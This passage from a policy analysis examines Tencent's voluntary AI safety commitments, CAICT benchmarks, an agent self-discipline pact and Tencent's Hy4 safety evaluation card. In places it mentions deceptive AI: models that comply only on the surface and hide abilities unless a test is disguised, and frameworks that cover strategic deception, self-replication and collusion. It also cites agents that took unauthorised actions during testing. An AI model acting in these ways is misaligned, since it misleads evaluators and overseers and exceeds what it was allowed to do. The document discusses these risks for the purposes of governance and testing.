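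The first five promises stayed nearly the same. The drafters rewrote the sixth, on research, and added a seventh on international cooperation and public education. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk scenarios. This is closer to the subject of a frontier-risk evaluation, but the drafters named no particular danger. Concordia AI reports that Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

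The rewrite also removed the reference to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The framework therefore covers misuse by people better than the original did, but covers loss of control less well.

Elmgren and colleagues call the framework a second round of commitments and note that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from it. On this reading, some companies passed up a chance to promise more.

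A commenter on the article called this highly misleading. The commenter argued that the framework is the alliance's plan for its next stage of work, and that companies had not signed it because it describes future tasks. The commenter also said that DeepSeek and others had only just reported on how they had carried out the original promises.

Each reading has some support in the document. It is a set of promises, which its preamble "solemnly" launches as a code of conduct, and that form would be unusual for a list of tasks. But the preamble presents CnAISDA's members, which are mainly research bodies, as the ones launching it. The announcement does not list the companies that signed, and says that CAICT will work with them through disclosure and test verification to put the framework into practice.

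The commenter's explanation fits the missing names better, since nobody published a list from which a company could be absent. Elmgren and colleagues are right that the text contains new commitments, regardless of who is supposed to make them. On either reading, Tencent signed the December 2024 text, including the clause on uncontrollable agents, and there is no good evidence that it accepted or refused the 2025 additions.

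### New tests and pacts in 2026

CAICT has since added more ways to check companies. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which places much more emphasis on frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT also invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of the year. Tencent could use the benchmark or the assessments to support its promise on model testing, but neither appears to have produced a frontier-risk result for a Hunyuan model.

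Companies do not seem to have made a second round of disclosures in 2026. The newest promise is a convention on developing agents. CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba, issued it on 4 November, the day Tencent launched Hy4.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the pact's eight measures. Four are mainly about growth: shared infrastructure, compatible systems, use in industry and wider access. The other four cover trust between agents, defences against attack, user protection and better internal oversight.

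Oversight is the relevant part for Tencent, whose agents had been in the news less than three weeks earlier. A strong oversight commitment would require a company to limit what an agent can reach, log what it does and be able to stop it. The published summary requires none of this, so Tencent's promise to control its agents' web access more tightly is still more specific than the summary.

### Tencent's principles and the search for a safety framework

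Tencent has published a short statement of five Responsible AI Principles. The company says AI should serve humanity, that it manages risks such as privacy breaches and misuse, and that it explains the limits of its AI to users. It also supports common technical standards.

The principle most relevant to severe risk describes a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks during research, deployment and operation. Tencent says this includes "setting safety red lines". These could be a first step towards risk thresholds, but the company doesn't specify any of them or explain what happens when a model crosses one.

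| What an outsider would look for | In the principles |
|---|---|
| A named safety body | "Robust internal governance", with no body named |
| A risk threshold | "Safety red lines", none of them defined |
| A rule for withholding a model | None |
| Outside review | None |

Tencent's annual environmental, social and governance (ESG) report is the other natural place for such information, because investors use it to find out which directors and committees are responsible for a risk. This assessment is based on the principles, not the latest ESG report. If that report names an AI safety committee with the power to delay a release, Tencent's record on the first promise would look considerably better.

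A frontier safety framework would bring these pieces together. It is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results would concern it and how it would respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. Tencent's principles, its Hy4 launch statements and CAICT's account of company practices do not mention such a framework from Tencent. This is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that Tencent has not published one, since a company with such a policy would have had good reason to cite it when launching Hy4. Tencent may still have an internal policy.

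There are hints of one. BigGo Finance reported that Tencent placed Hy4 well below a high-risk level in biology, which it could hardly have done without some idea of where that level is. Tencent also said it wanted a more responsible approach to training, open-sourcing and release, according to InternetUA.

Tencent could build on an existing Chinese framework. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one with red lines and early warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. They have already tried it out on 18 models.

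CAICT also advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept and to let this guide their business plans. Its 2026 report also goes further than the commitments on deception, recommending tests for models that follow the rules only on the surface. For example, developers could disguise a test as an ordinary task to bring out hidden abilities. Asking Tencent to publish a threshold and test for deception would therefore hold it to advice from the institute that drafted Tencent's commitments.

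### Do voluntary commitments change conduct?

Supporters of such promises argue that they help shape later law. Singer points out that AIIA working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects the new commitments to lead to rules as well has a reason to build a red team now. The ministry's backing also puts more pressure on companies than a purely private pledge would.

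Concern for its reputation may also push Tencent to keep its commitments. China Daily reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted the promises of the 17 Chinese companies. Tencent gets some of that credit abroad, and could lose it by becoming known for ignoring its promises. But if companies get the credit for signing, they have less reason to do the expensive work of keeping their promises.

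The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from the United States. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent, according to the study's abstract. All the companies had made voluntary promises to the same government, so signing alone did not reliably indicate what a company would do.

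The study has two limits that also apply to Tencent. It used public information, so a company that tested its models privately would get a low score. It also measured whether companies did what they had promised, not whether the promise made them do it. OpenAI might have published much of the same material anyway.

Tencent's disclosures over time offer a rough check on whether signing the commitments changed its conduct. If it had, the disclosures should have improved after December 2024 and stayed better. They improved at first, with the TurboS report of May 2025, but then got worse, and the three model cards from April to August 2026 have no safety section.

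The commitments are a weak explanation for the large improvement that came with Hy4, almost two years after Tencent signed them. By then Tencent had more immediate reasons to improve. Moonshot had announced limits on its own model's hacking skills in October, Tencent's agents had caused a public embarrassment the same month, and fear of AI-assisted hacking was widespread. The commitments may still have helped, for example by giving safety staff an argument to use inside the company.

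A different objection concerns what Chinese companies mean by "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that ten of the 17 original signatories had input into national standards that took effect in November 2025. It also describes sample questions, partly written by a key body in the drafting process, that treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. A company could sincerely believe it had kept its testing promise by running the content tests that Chinese rules already require. The objection is weaker for Hy4, because Tencent named cyberattack and biological risk and said it had tested for both.

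Scepticism about promises also comes from within China. Dong (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, begins *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* with the 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AISI recorded in tests of agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Both companies have published far more about safety than Tencent, so detailed promises and policies do not prevent such behaviour, though testing did at least reveal it.

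American companies have since made a promise that includes more checking. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies signed an accord at the White House, according to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). It calls for internal controls, a team to run them, independent outside assessment, and an independent board committee to ensure the company fixes what the assessors find. It is also voluntary and has no penalties, so it may fail too. But an outside assessor can discover a breach the company would rather hide, and the AIIA commitments don't provide for outside assessment.

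### What the Hy4 safety evaluation card adds

The card Tencent published on 20 November is the most specific evidence yet that the company is keeping its promises on testing and transparency. Tencent says the card covers cyberattack and biological risk, and outsiders can use it to examine a particular model rather than a general statement of principle.

A card for one release does not fill the gaps in the record for earlier models. Hy3 and Hy4 preview are still available, and their users need results for those models. Publishing one card also does not oblige Tencent to publish another for the next release, but a standing policy would.

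A model card also comes out after testing. Unless Hy4's card defines the high-risk level and states the consequence of reaching it, Tencent could change the level when a stronger model arrives. Tencent could prevent this by publishing the level and the consequence, in a page or two, before it tests the next Hunyuan model.
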